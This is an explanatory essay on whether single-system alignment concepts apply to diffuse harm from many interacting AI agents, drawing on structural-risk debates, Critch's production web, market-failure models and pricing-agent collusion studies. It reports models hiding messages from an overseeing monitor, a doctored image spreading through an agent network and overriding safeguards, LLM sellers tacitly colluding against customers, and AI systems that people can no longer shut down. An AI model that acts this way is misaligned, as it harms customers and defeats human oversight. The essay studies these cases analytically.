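# Which alignment concepts apply when harm comes from no single agent's goals

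## Alignment of a single AI system, and harm that no single agent aims at

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people want them to. Most of its terms come from thinking about whether a single model does what the people who build or use it intend. Companies are beginning to deploy AI systems that trade, negotiate, write and advise alongside one another, and interactions between these systems may cause harm even when none of them is at fault. Whether these terms still apply to such harm depends first on what they mean.

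An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to pursue a task, with some freedom in how it does so. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An alignment target is whatever a system ought to be aligned to, such as an instruction, a person's interests or a fair procedure. For example, if an agent orders parts for a manufacturer, the manufacturer is its principal, and its target might be the wording of the order it received or, more ambitiously, the manufacturer's interests.

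Intent alignment means that an AI system is trying to do what its principal wants. Outcome alignment means that the results are what people want, whatever any system was trying to do. Even with a single system, one can hold without the other, as when the purchasing agent faithfully orders the wrong part because of a misprint in the catalogue. Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to be corrected, changed or shut down by those entitled to do so. Deception is causing someone to believe something false as a means to an end.

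These concepts presuppose an identifiable system, an aim, and someone the system answers to. Intent alignment compares the system's aim with what its principal wants, so it needs all three. Corrigibility needs a system whose aims might give it a reason to resist being switched off, and a person with the authority to switch it off. Deception needs a deceiver with a purpose, and it matters most for alignment when the system deceives the person who oversees it. Outcome alignment is looser because its definition does not depend on aims, but in practice people apply it to the results of a particular system's work for particular people.

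Current definitions make the first presupposition explicit. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They take "knowingly" very broadly. A harmful output counts if it has an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that therefore lies in the system or its training. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings, as when a system tells a normally funny joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. An examiner can therefore judge misalignment, for a given input, from the model alone. The same holds for the danger that worries Shah and colleagues most, deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people do not share and deliberately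 disempowers them to reach it. They write that other kinds of risk require looking at the broader setting in which people deploy the system.

### Accident, misuse and structure

A technology can do harm even when it works as designed and nobody misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought this familiar observation into the debate on AI policy, where analysts had mostly sorted risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, for instance to make a fake video of a politician. Accidents happen when AI systems behave in unintended ways, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to one agent, a malicious user or an incautious engineer, who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently.

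They proposed adding a structural perspective. Structural risk comes from the incentives and circumstances under which people build and use a technology, not from malice or malfunction alone. They assumed that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier or noise set the snow moving.

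Technology can also change the situations in which people make decisions. According to one prominent account of the origins of the First World War, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped turn largely defensive moves into a general war. The railways worked as intended. Historians still dispute how much they mattered, so the case is only an illustration. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, even a defensively minded state might feel pressed to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve no AI system.

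The situation in which an AI system is developed can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and the company's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that more skilled engineers might have helped, but the pressure on them would have remained.

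Later classifications keep structural risk as a category. Shah and colleagues divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. This splits the older category of accidents into misalignment, where the system "knew" of the harm in their broad sense, and mistakes, where it did not. They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented by changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. They then set these risks aside, writing that they often need their own tailored approaches, and new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

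### Safety as a property of people and institutions too

If circumstances help to cause harm, testing a model on its own cannot establish that it is safe. This is the central claim of the sociotechnical view, which holds that safety depends on people and institutions as well as on the machine. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) takes this claim from safety engineering. Industries that handled hazardous materials in closed settings used to examine how each component could fail, then judge the whole plant by the combined results. That method does not work where software and people interact with great freedom, because some failures then come from the interaction rather than from any single component.

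Weidinger and colleagues therefore propose three layers of evaluation, each adding more context. The first, capability, covers what the model and its technical parts do when tested in isolation. The second, human interaction, covers who uses the system, what they use it for, and what happens to them. The third, systemic impact, covers the system's effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. Misinformation shows why all three are needed. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. The second layer is needed to find out whether people believe them, since that depends on the reader and on how clearly the application labels its output. The third is needed to find out whether public trust in the news declines, since that depends on sharing habits and the strength of fact-checking institutions, which studies of single users would not reveal.

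Some effects appear only at the third layer. For example, what people write and discover can become more alike when very many of them rely on similar models. A harm too slight in each conversation to show up in a study of individual users can also add up across a population. Evaluators have long paid least attention to this layer, partly because social systems are noisy and many effects show only after deployment. In a review of existing safety evaluations, Google DeepMind (2023) found that 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The count is three years old and covers only generative AI. But Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) still wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems would soon be interacting.

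### Diffuse harm

The systemic layer includes what one popular system does to the society around it. Harm that comes from many agents acting on one another is a narrower matter and needs its own definition. Diffuse harm is harm that arises from the interaction of many agents under three conditions:

1. No agent aims at the harm.
2. Each agent's conduct makes sense by the lights of its own principal.
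3. Removing any one agent leaves most of the harm in place.

The first condition concerns what an agent aims at, not what it foresees. A factory owner who knows that the factory's smoke adds to a city's smog does not aim at smog, and would be just as happy to make the same goods without it. The second condition excludes disobedience and malfunction, because it requires that an informed principal would approve of what the agent did, given what everyone else is doing. In the third, "removing" an agent means supposing that it never acted, since shutting it down after the harm has occurred would not test the condition.

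The third condition can be met in two ways. An AI agent's share of the harm may be small, as one car's share of traffic is, so a conscientious owner who withdraws the agent reduces the harm only slightly. Or another agent may take its place, so withdrawing it doesn't reduce the harm at all.

Several recent works claim that harm of roughly this kind is possible among AI agents. Hammond and colleagues observe that a system may work as intended locally while contributing to significant harm globally. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), a system may be unsafe as a whole even if all its components are compliant, depending on incentives and on how the components are connected. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, give the example of an information cascade, in which agents that would never spread a falsehood on their own amplify one by responding to each other.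 The first category in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks to whole societies, is "diffusion of responsibility", in which a scattered collection of creators builds the technology and nobody is uniquely accountable for it. This category concerns who is accountable for a harm, and even when nobody is, there can still be a single point at which someone could have prevented it.

### The production web

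Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes diffuse harm at its most extreme in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" refers to futures with several powerful actors equipped with AI instead of one. In the story, competing technology firms turn an algorithm that combines language with planning into management software, which reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their job. Companies that automate less fall behind, so companies feel strong pressure to automate. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers until they form a "production web" that needs no input from outside, and the human workers leave with generous severance.

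For a long time people have little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail they might have used to monitor events. Antitrust law offers no remedy, because it depends on showing that consumers are worse off, and they seem to be better off. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies' facilities for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Production then gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not, and humanity dies out.

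Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their own rules or lose significance. A fast version begins with autonomous trading organisations that broker deals in a new digital currency, and it reaches its crisis in little more than a year. Critch argues that competitive pressure to produce drives all the versions, and that it matters little which company, bank or government takes which step.

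Critch calls a process of this sort a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. His simple example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people may also lead at different moments while the rest follow, so the process is agnostic about who does what. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to separate that friend from the group. Critch suggests that, similarly, aligning or shutting down individual AI systems might fail to avert a harmful process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them operate.

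Feedback, which Critch calls a control loop, keeps such a process on course. In the production web, any producer that is slower than its competitors loses business to them, and this loss corrects departures from the trend. Robust agent-agnostic processes can also protect people. Critch approves of a proposal for private regulators to compete at finding ways to control AI risk, which would be one such process. He declines to treat these processes as agents because he thinks doing so would add more confusion than it is worth. Whether a group of AI systems could ever qualify as an agent is a further question.

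The production web mostly meets the three conditions for diffuse harm. The first holds because no company sets out to end humanity, and the third because a company that refused to automate would lose its place to one that did. The second holds less clearly. Early on, buying management software is plainly sensible for each company. Later, the boards no longer know what their companies are pursuing, and Critch describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training, which has led to a dispute over whether the story needs misaligned systems. The story is weak evidence. Critch supports it mainly by arguing that readers who find it easy to imagine probably find its market forces realistic, which will not persuade a reader who expects governments to act sooner. But it does show that the three conditions can hold together over a long chain of events, without depending on the particular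 agents involved.

### Near misses

Many troubling things that groups of AI agents can do do not meet the definition. The concepts developed for single systems still apply to most of them, because there is a culprit or a fault to find.

Secret collusion is the clearest case. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion generally as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, as when firms agree to keep prices high. They report an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one language model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable model watched for hidden content. Without any training in the technique, GPT-4 got its messages through undetected 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%. These are old models, and GPT-4, the strongest, did best. However well such agents hide, they violate the first condition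 because the sender intends to get something past the overseer, and an investigator can identify the deceiver, the accomplice and the purpose.

Pricing software that learns to avoid competition without exchanging messages is harder to classify. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that adjust prices to those of their rivals. According to a study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Hammond and colleagues, margins rose by 28% where two stations shared a market and by 9% across markets with more than one station. The owners need not have asked for this, and Hammond and colleagues note that it is hard to attribute an intent to collude to such simple programs. But where there are only two stations, either could end the arrangement by cutting its price, so the third condition fails in the markets where margins rose most. The condition might well hold in a market with dozens of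 sellers. Whether the harm was then diffuse would depend on whether a program that has learned to keep its price high also "aims" at that price, which the definition leaves unclear.

A single fault shared by copies of one model can look like a failure of the whole group. Suppose a hundred firms use the same model to screen invoices, and it overlooks the same fraud in all of them. No copy aims at the loss, and removing one copy would prevent the loss at only one firm. But the case does not meet the second condition, because no principal wants its fraud screen to miss fraud. The copies also do not need to interact for the harm to occur, and the developer can repair the fault in one place.

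The problem is harder to fix when the models come from different developers, but the conclusion is the same. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and it also occurred between models from different companies. An organisation that has three models check each other's work may therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation. However, the choices that lead to this uniformity do cause a diffuse harm. Each firm has good reason to pick the most accurate model available, but each choice reduces the variety that would have limited a common failure, and no firm can restore that variety alone.

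The remaining case that nearly qualifies is a single faulty or corrupted system whose error spreads. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image, placed in a network of up to a million AI agents, passed from agent to agent during routine exchanges and overrode their safeguards. The number of steps it took to compromise the network grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. The damage was widespread, but it all came from one image and would not have happened without it, so the third condition fails. The first condition also fails, because an attacker made the image.

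Errors that build up gradually come much closer to diffuse harm. Hammond and colleagues took 100 news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite the articles in different styles, such as a version for teenagers or a humorous one. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new text. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. No single rewrite accounts for the decline, and most of it would remain if any one were left out. Whether the chain meets the second condition depends on what each client wanted. It is a small example of diffuse harm if each client wanted a new style, such as a funny version, and did not mind losing a detail, but a series of eight small malfunctions if every client expected the rewrite to keep the facts.

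### Whether "structural" names a separate class

A natural objection to these categories is that a real disaster can fall under several of them. The Uber crash involved a commercial incentive, but engineers also made a poor decision, which some would call reckless. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone accepted much of this objection in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They treat structure as a perspective on any risk rather than a fixed list of risks, so the question "what share of AI risk is structural?" has no good answer. They still thought it useful to pick out risks with important structural causes. Some of their examples involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as when competent, well-meaning organisations hand over control step by step to stay competitive.

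Clarke later went further in a comment under the post, writing that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. He said one could call a risk structural when it is "mostly" a matter of incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means, and he had come to find the extra abstraction unnecessary and confusing. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, also stresses how the classes interlock but draws the opposite lesson. He argues for studying the larger social and technical system more closely because it influences accidents and misuse as well.

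David Krueger, an AI researcher, objected to the older headings, "accident" and "misuse", for a different reason. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argued that most x-risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is structural, as climate change is. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, when in his view developers know the danger and accept some of it for private gain. "Misuse" suggests that someone wants the harm, and he thought almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In the discussion under Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, the first author of the later DeepMind plan, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger conceded the point about rhetoric, but he worried that without the word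 "structural" people would think developers need only be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less cautious.

Much of that exchange concerns blame, which is a separate question from prevention. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post mentions a legal scale that shows the difference. It runs from intent, through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about), down to accident. Each level describes one person's state of mind. In a diffuse harm, all the principals might have acted with oblique intent or recklessness, fully aware of what they were adding to, even though none of them could have prevented the outcome by stopping. Calling a harm diffuse therefore does not clear anyone of blame.

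Clarke's objection is sound against any scheme that sorts disasters by their causes. The definition of diffuse harm avoids part of it, because its third condition concerns what would have prevented the harm, which is still a meaningful question when motives are mixed. The definition also relies on the word "most", so its boundary is vague. But researchers can estimate the quantity, at least in a simulation, by running the same group of agents with and without one member. Pierucci and colleagues recommend similar experiments, in which researchers change what the agents can see of each other, the order in which they act, what they remember or how alike they are, and observe whether the collective pattern persists.

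*TASRA* argues that a classification, even a complete one, is worth having only if it reveals new risks or points to useful interventions. By that standard, the term "structural" is still modestly useful, because it directs people toward remedies that act on many agents at once. Critch's account of the production web is useful in a similar way. Saying that many companies together destroyed humanity suggests giving each of them a stronger preference against doing so, while saying that competitive pressure drove people out of control suggests reducing the pressure. Critch regards the descriptions as compatible and both remedies as arguably necessary. Shah and colleagues point out that even remedies that act on everyone depend in part on work with single models, because a regulator can require all models to follow a given rule only if developers know how to make a model follow one.

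## Market failure as a model of the problem

For more than a century, economists have studied outcomes that everyone helps to produce but nobody wants. A market failure occurs when people who trade and compete in their own interest leave themselves or others worse off than necessary. The usual cause is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no say in it. For example, a factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the harm that the smoke does to the neighbours. The same reasoning should apply to AI agents that faithfully serve principals whose interests conflict, and economists have already worked out several remedies.

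### The ten-firm example

Suppose ten firms each have an AI agent that serves its owner perfectly. Each owner can either have people check the agent's work or let it run unchecked. Running unchecked is faster and gains the owner 3 units of whatever that owner values, but each of the ten owners, including the one responsible, loses 1 unit. For instance, the unchecked agents might fill a shared marketplace with unverified offers that every firm must spend time sorting.

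Suppose *k* of the other nine firms run their agents unchecked. An owner who keeps the checks gets −*k*. An owner who drops them gets 3 − (*k* + 1), or 2 − *k*, which is better by 2 whatever *k* is.

| Other firms running unchecked | Owner keeps the checks | Owner drops the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 6 | −6 | −4 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

Here dropping the checks is a dominant strategy for every owner, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do. The only equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own, is therefore for all ten to drop the checks, and each ends at 3 − 10 = −7. If all ten had kept the checks, each would have had 0. Moving from −7 to 0 would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. But no owner has a reason to go first, because an owner who restores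 the checks alone falls from −7 to −9, while the other nine rise only to −6.

The example meets the three conditions for diffuse harm. No agent aims at the damage. Each owner would approve of their agent's choice, knowing what the others are doing. And if one firm stops, the owners' combined losses fall only from 70 to 63. More loyalty would not help, since the agents are already perfectly loyal.

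*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco on which three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software treats the bookings as real demand. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, although every system has performed its task flawlessly. The phantom bookings create an externality because each one helps one diner but makes the booking records less reliable for everybody.

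### Charges and agreements

One remedy, which the economist Arthur Pigou developed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), is to charge each owner for the damage their agent does to others. An unchecked agent costs the nine other owners 1 each, so the corrective charge is 9. This turns an owner's gain of 2 from dropping the checks into a loss of 7. Any charge above 2 would be enough to make owners keep the checks, and once they all do, nobody pays it.

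The exact size of the charge matters when firms differ and the regulator does not know how much each of them gains. Suppose running an agent unchecked does total damage of 10, of which 9 falls on others. If one owner would gain 12, it is better on balance to let that agent run, and the owner would still choose to run it under a charge of 9. If another owner would gain only 5, the damage exceeds the gain, and a charge of 9 would stop this owner but a charge of 3 would not. Charging each owner for the damage to others therefore leads owners to run agents unchecked only when their gain exceeds the total damage, and the regulator does not have to know the gain. The regulator does need to know the size of the damage and be able to tell whether an agent ran unchecked.

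Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected can sometimes settle such matters themselves. If bargaining is easy, and everyone knows who is entitled to do what and can enforce a contract, they should reach an agreement that captures every available shared gain. Each of the ten owners would sign a contract to keep the checks if the other nine did too, because each would move from −7 to 0. Some alignment researchers expect capable agents to negotiate such contracts for their owners.

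The contract has to be binding because even if nine firms keep their promise, the tenth gains 2 by breaking its own. It also helps if the contract takes effect only when everyone signs. Four firms could benefit from a pact without the others, since each would get −6 instead of −7. But the six firms outside the pact would get −3 each, so every firm would prefer to be one of the six.

Bargaining fails more completely when the damage falls on outsiders. Suppose each unchecked agent still does 10 in damage, but to a hundred members of the public instead of the ten owners. Each owner now gains 3 and loses nothing, so the owners have nothing to negotiate about. Together they gain 30 and do 100 in damage. In principle, the public could pay each owner slightly more than 3 to stop, and both sides would be better off. But each person loses only 1 and would rather let others pay, and some of those affected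 might be children or people not yet born, who cannot negotiate. A charge would still work, but it would now have to be 10 to match the damage to others.

### How large the loss can be

The ten-firm example shows that sensible choices can make everyone worse off, but not how large the loss is in any real case. Computer scientists measure this loss with the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a coordinator could achieve. A ratio of 1 means that the lack of coordination causes no loss.

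The standard illustration, which also goes back to Pigou, has two roads between the same two towns. One always takes an hour. The other takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so all the drivers take it and everyone drives for an hour. A coordinator could send half the drivers down each road. Half would then drive for an hour and half for thirty minutes, an average of three quarters of an hour. This is the best split, because the average time, *x*² + (1 − *x*), is lowest when *x* is one half. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

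That loss is modest, and Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 on any road network where the delay on each road rises linearly with its traffic. But the ratio can be far higher if delays rise more steeply. Suppose the second road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full and then clogs suddenly. All the drivers still take it and drive for an hour. A coordinator who kept about a fifth of them off it would cut the average to about 17 minutes, which makes the ratio about 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as delays rise even more steeply.

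The severity of the loss in the ten-firm example also depends on factors unrelated to the owners' incentives. If each firm's business is otherwise worth 100, dropping the checks leaves its owner with 93, a loss of 7%. If the business is worth 8, the owner is left with 1. The owners have the same reason to drop the checks in both cases. An argument that competition traps AI agents in a harmful pattern, as in Andrew Critch's story of the production web, therefore also needs a premise about how quickly the damage grows.

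### Evidence from pricing software

Price-setting software provides some of the best evidence on how automated agents with rival owners behave together, though the roles are partly reversed. Undercutting a rival is like running unchecked, because each seller gains by it but all of them lose profits when everybody does it. Customers are the outsiders, and they benefit when sellers fail to restrain themselves. The worry is that pricing agents will avoid undercutting each other, at the customers' expense.

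Sellers can do this without a contract if they meet repeatedly. Suppose the ten firms choose every month, and each keeps its checks until another firm drops them, then drops its own for good. The first firm to drop its checks gains 2 once and loses 7 in every later month. Dropping them leaves a firm worse off overall if its owners value next month's result at more than two ninths of this month's. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high this way without an agreement.

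Modern research on whether software can learn to collude by itself builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The study used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running score of how profitable each one is in each situation. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They responded to a price cut with a period of low prices, then gradually returned to high ones.

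It was unclear whether firms would use such programs, because they need long, costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models do not need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, or of the competitor being a machine.

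Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. They rose further under the version that repeated the goal of profit than under the one that contained a reminder that lower prices usually sell more. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the version that had produced the higher prices. The product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.92. The agents charged 1.79 on average.

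Having two identical sellers favours high prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, which were agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent "patient" by telling it to maximise profit over a long period, or "short-sighted" by telling it to consider only the present.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
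|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers brought prices down. Keppo and colleagues expected this, because a short-sighted seller has more to gain from undercutting, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably tell when to retaliate. A difference in model size did not help customers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

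As with the German petrol stations, prices rose most where there were few sellers and one of them might have ended the arrangement alone. With five sellers, the case most relevant to diffuse harm, the effect nearly disappeared. These experiments are therefore good evidence that agents can harm outsiders by serving their owners well, but much weaker evidence about harm that persists when any one agent withdraws.

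Prices also depend on how a company connects a model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied a market in which two firms sell the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. High prices should be hardest to sustain in this kind of market, and most older learning programs did end up charging close to cost. Language-model agents kept prices well above that level when they set a new price every round after seeing the full record of both sellers' prices. Other agents saw only a summary of past results, and every 25 rounds they issued a set of probabilities from which a program drew prices. When these agents played each other, prices moved toward the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting a pricing agent's model and instructions is not enough, because these deployment choices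 also affect the price.

### Whether the agents intend to collude

Fish and colleagues looked in the agents' notes for the reasons behind their prices. They rewound the experiment to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's profit margin per unit. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about as much. The agents' prices also tended to follow the competitor's previous price up and down, as they would if each agent were rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. Fish and colleagues concluded that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

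Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment more directly. They copied a market while it was running, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its competitor's behaviour with that in the original market. A competitor maximising only that round's profit would also lower its price somewhat, so they counted a response as punishment only if it was stronger than that and the forced cut left the first seller no better off.

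Q-learning programs clearly punished a competitor's price cut, lowering their own prices by 1.3 times the size of the cut. Of nine language-model pricing agents that acted on instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its immediate profit would have matched only 37% of it, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs. Many of the other agents seemed to set prices by fixed rules. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which should not change the best strategy, six of seven agents' prices shifted relative to the competitive level. Such an agent may charge too much because it misreads the market, without enforcing high prices on its competitor.

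Their results also weaken the earlier evidence about motives. An agent that cared only about the current round had no reason to punish, yet its prices showed the same kind of link to the competitor's previous price that Fish and colleagues had found. Agents based on open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but did not retaliate. The experiment with replaced notes shows that what an agent writes can affect its price, but it can still be a poor guide to the agent's strategy.

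In another experiment, Tran and Yu trained a very small model against different competitors. One version learned to keep its price high against a competitor that copied its last price. Another learned to match the cuts of a competitor that often undercut it. When Tran and Yu paired each version with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first pair, a seller could profit by cutting its price by 10%, because the other did not react. In the second, the other seller matched the cut and made it unprofitable, although this happened in only four of nine training runs. Neither version had been trained to run a cartel, and an observer could not tell from the prices alone which pair was enforcing one.

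Keppo and colleagues argue that this distinction matters little for policy, because high prices hurt customers whatever process produces them. The harm is the same, but the remedy depends on the cause. Restricting what sellers can see of each other's prices might prevent them from threatening retaliation, but it would not help with an agent that has misjudged the market. Present evidence does not show that language-model sellers in general intend to collude. GPT-5.2 comes closest, since it responds to price cuts in a way that could sustain high prices, but matching cuts does not show that it aims to form a cartel.

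Under competition law, collusion requires an agreement between parties, so high prices set by autonomous programs that never communicate are generally lawful, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains. The cases brought to US courts so far fit this rule. In one, sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

In a speech in May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, said that algorithmic pricing can be criminal if prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed, according to Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*. Epstein Becker Green's *Remarks Provide DOJ Viewpoint on Algorithmic Collusion and Possible Criminal Liability* reports that one sign of an agreement would be an understanding among competitors that software will use their confidential data to set each other's prices. But merchants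 who each bought a pricing agent in good faith would have no such understanding. Fish and colleagues note that a careful merchant might even ask the model whether it would collude and get the answer no, as they did with ChatGPT.

The legal scholar and economist Joseph Harrington has proposed identifying collusion by looking for strategies of reward and punishment instead of high prices. This would cover Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, but *Learning to Charge More* points out that tests for punishment can miss high prices that arise without it. Banning pricing software would also remove its benefits. Fisher (2025) cites evidence that software that tracks the market closely can lead landlords to lower rents during a downturn.

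### Limits of the analogy

The simple model of market failure takes people's preferences and purchasing power as given and assumes a regulator outside the market. Economists have studied what happens when each of these three assumptions fails. The model's remedies depend on all three, and AI could weaken them all at once.

Preferences matter because they determine what counts as an improvement. Suppose the ten owners spend years reading news and advice written by unchecked agents, and come to mind the damage only a fifth as much. Each agent now lowers each owner's result by 0.2, so an owner's result when all ten run unchecked is 3 − 2 = 1. By the model's measure, the market failure is gone, although the agents behave exactly as before. We cannot tell from the model whether the owners have learned that the damage was never serious or have been led to stop caring about it. Answering that requires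 a view about which changes of preference are legitimate, and the concept of a Pareto improvement does not provide one.

People can also lose the ability to act on their preferences. Trivedi and colleagues describe how radiologists who work with AI diagnostic systems could gradually lose their skill at reading scans unaided, while juniors who train with the systems never fully acquire it. The ten-firm example assumes that human checks remain available. After enough years without practice, there might be nobody able to do the checks, even if all the owners agreed to restore them.

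Markets and many estimates of damage depend on what people are able to pay. If AI agents took over most paid work and the income went to a small group of owners, many people would have less money. The public in the earlier example could then no longer afford to pay the firms to stop. A regulator who estimated the damage by asking what people would pay to avoid it would also set a lower charge, even though the harm was the same. Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to losses that fall on the poor, but market prices do not reveal the weights, so someone has to choose them.

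A regulator must be able to observe what the agents do, respond in time, and resist pressure from the firms. Trivedi and colleagues note that an AI developer can change a model's behaviour in days, while organisations take months to adapt and legislation can take years. A charge of 9 may be out of date by the time it takes effect. The firms' support for regulation depends on who bears the damage. In the original ten-firm example, every owner would welcome a charge that applied to all ten, because each would end at 0 instead of −7. If the damage falls on the public, each owner has a reason to spend up to 3 to prevent the charge.

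Regulators can also fall into the trap, as in the version of the production web in which countries relax their rules to compete for companies. If ten such countries take the place of the ten firms, no government above them can impose a charge. They would have to rely on a binding agreement, which is harder to enforce between states than between firms under one legal system.

In one respect, though, AI agents may be easier to govern than the people in an economics textbook, because the rules by which they interact are design choices, as Pierucci and colleagues observe. Experiments by Bichler and colleagues suggest that such choices can greatly affect prices. *Institutional AI* goes further and treats alignment as changing what agents gain and lose by their actions, through prizes and sanctions applied while they operate. Experiments with governed markets have begun to test this idea.

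## Intent alignment: whether it carries over from each system to all of them

Charges, contracts and governed markets change the circumstances in which AI agents act. Some alignment researchers expect that good enough agents would make much of this intervention unnecessary, because an agent that truly served its principal would foresee a collective disaster, warn about it, and help people avoid it. Whether they are right depends on what serving a principal involves and what happens when every agent does it.

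### Trying to do what the principal wants

The usual definition of intent alignment comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. He compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying hard to help but can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that the employer would mind it. The definition covers only motives, not knowledge or ability, so learning more about the employer makes the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. An aligned system might also build a misaligned one by mistake.

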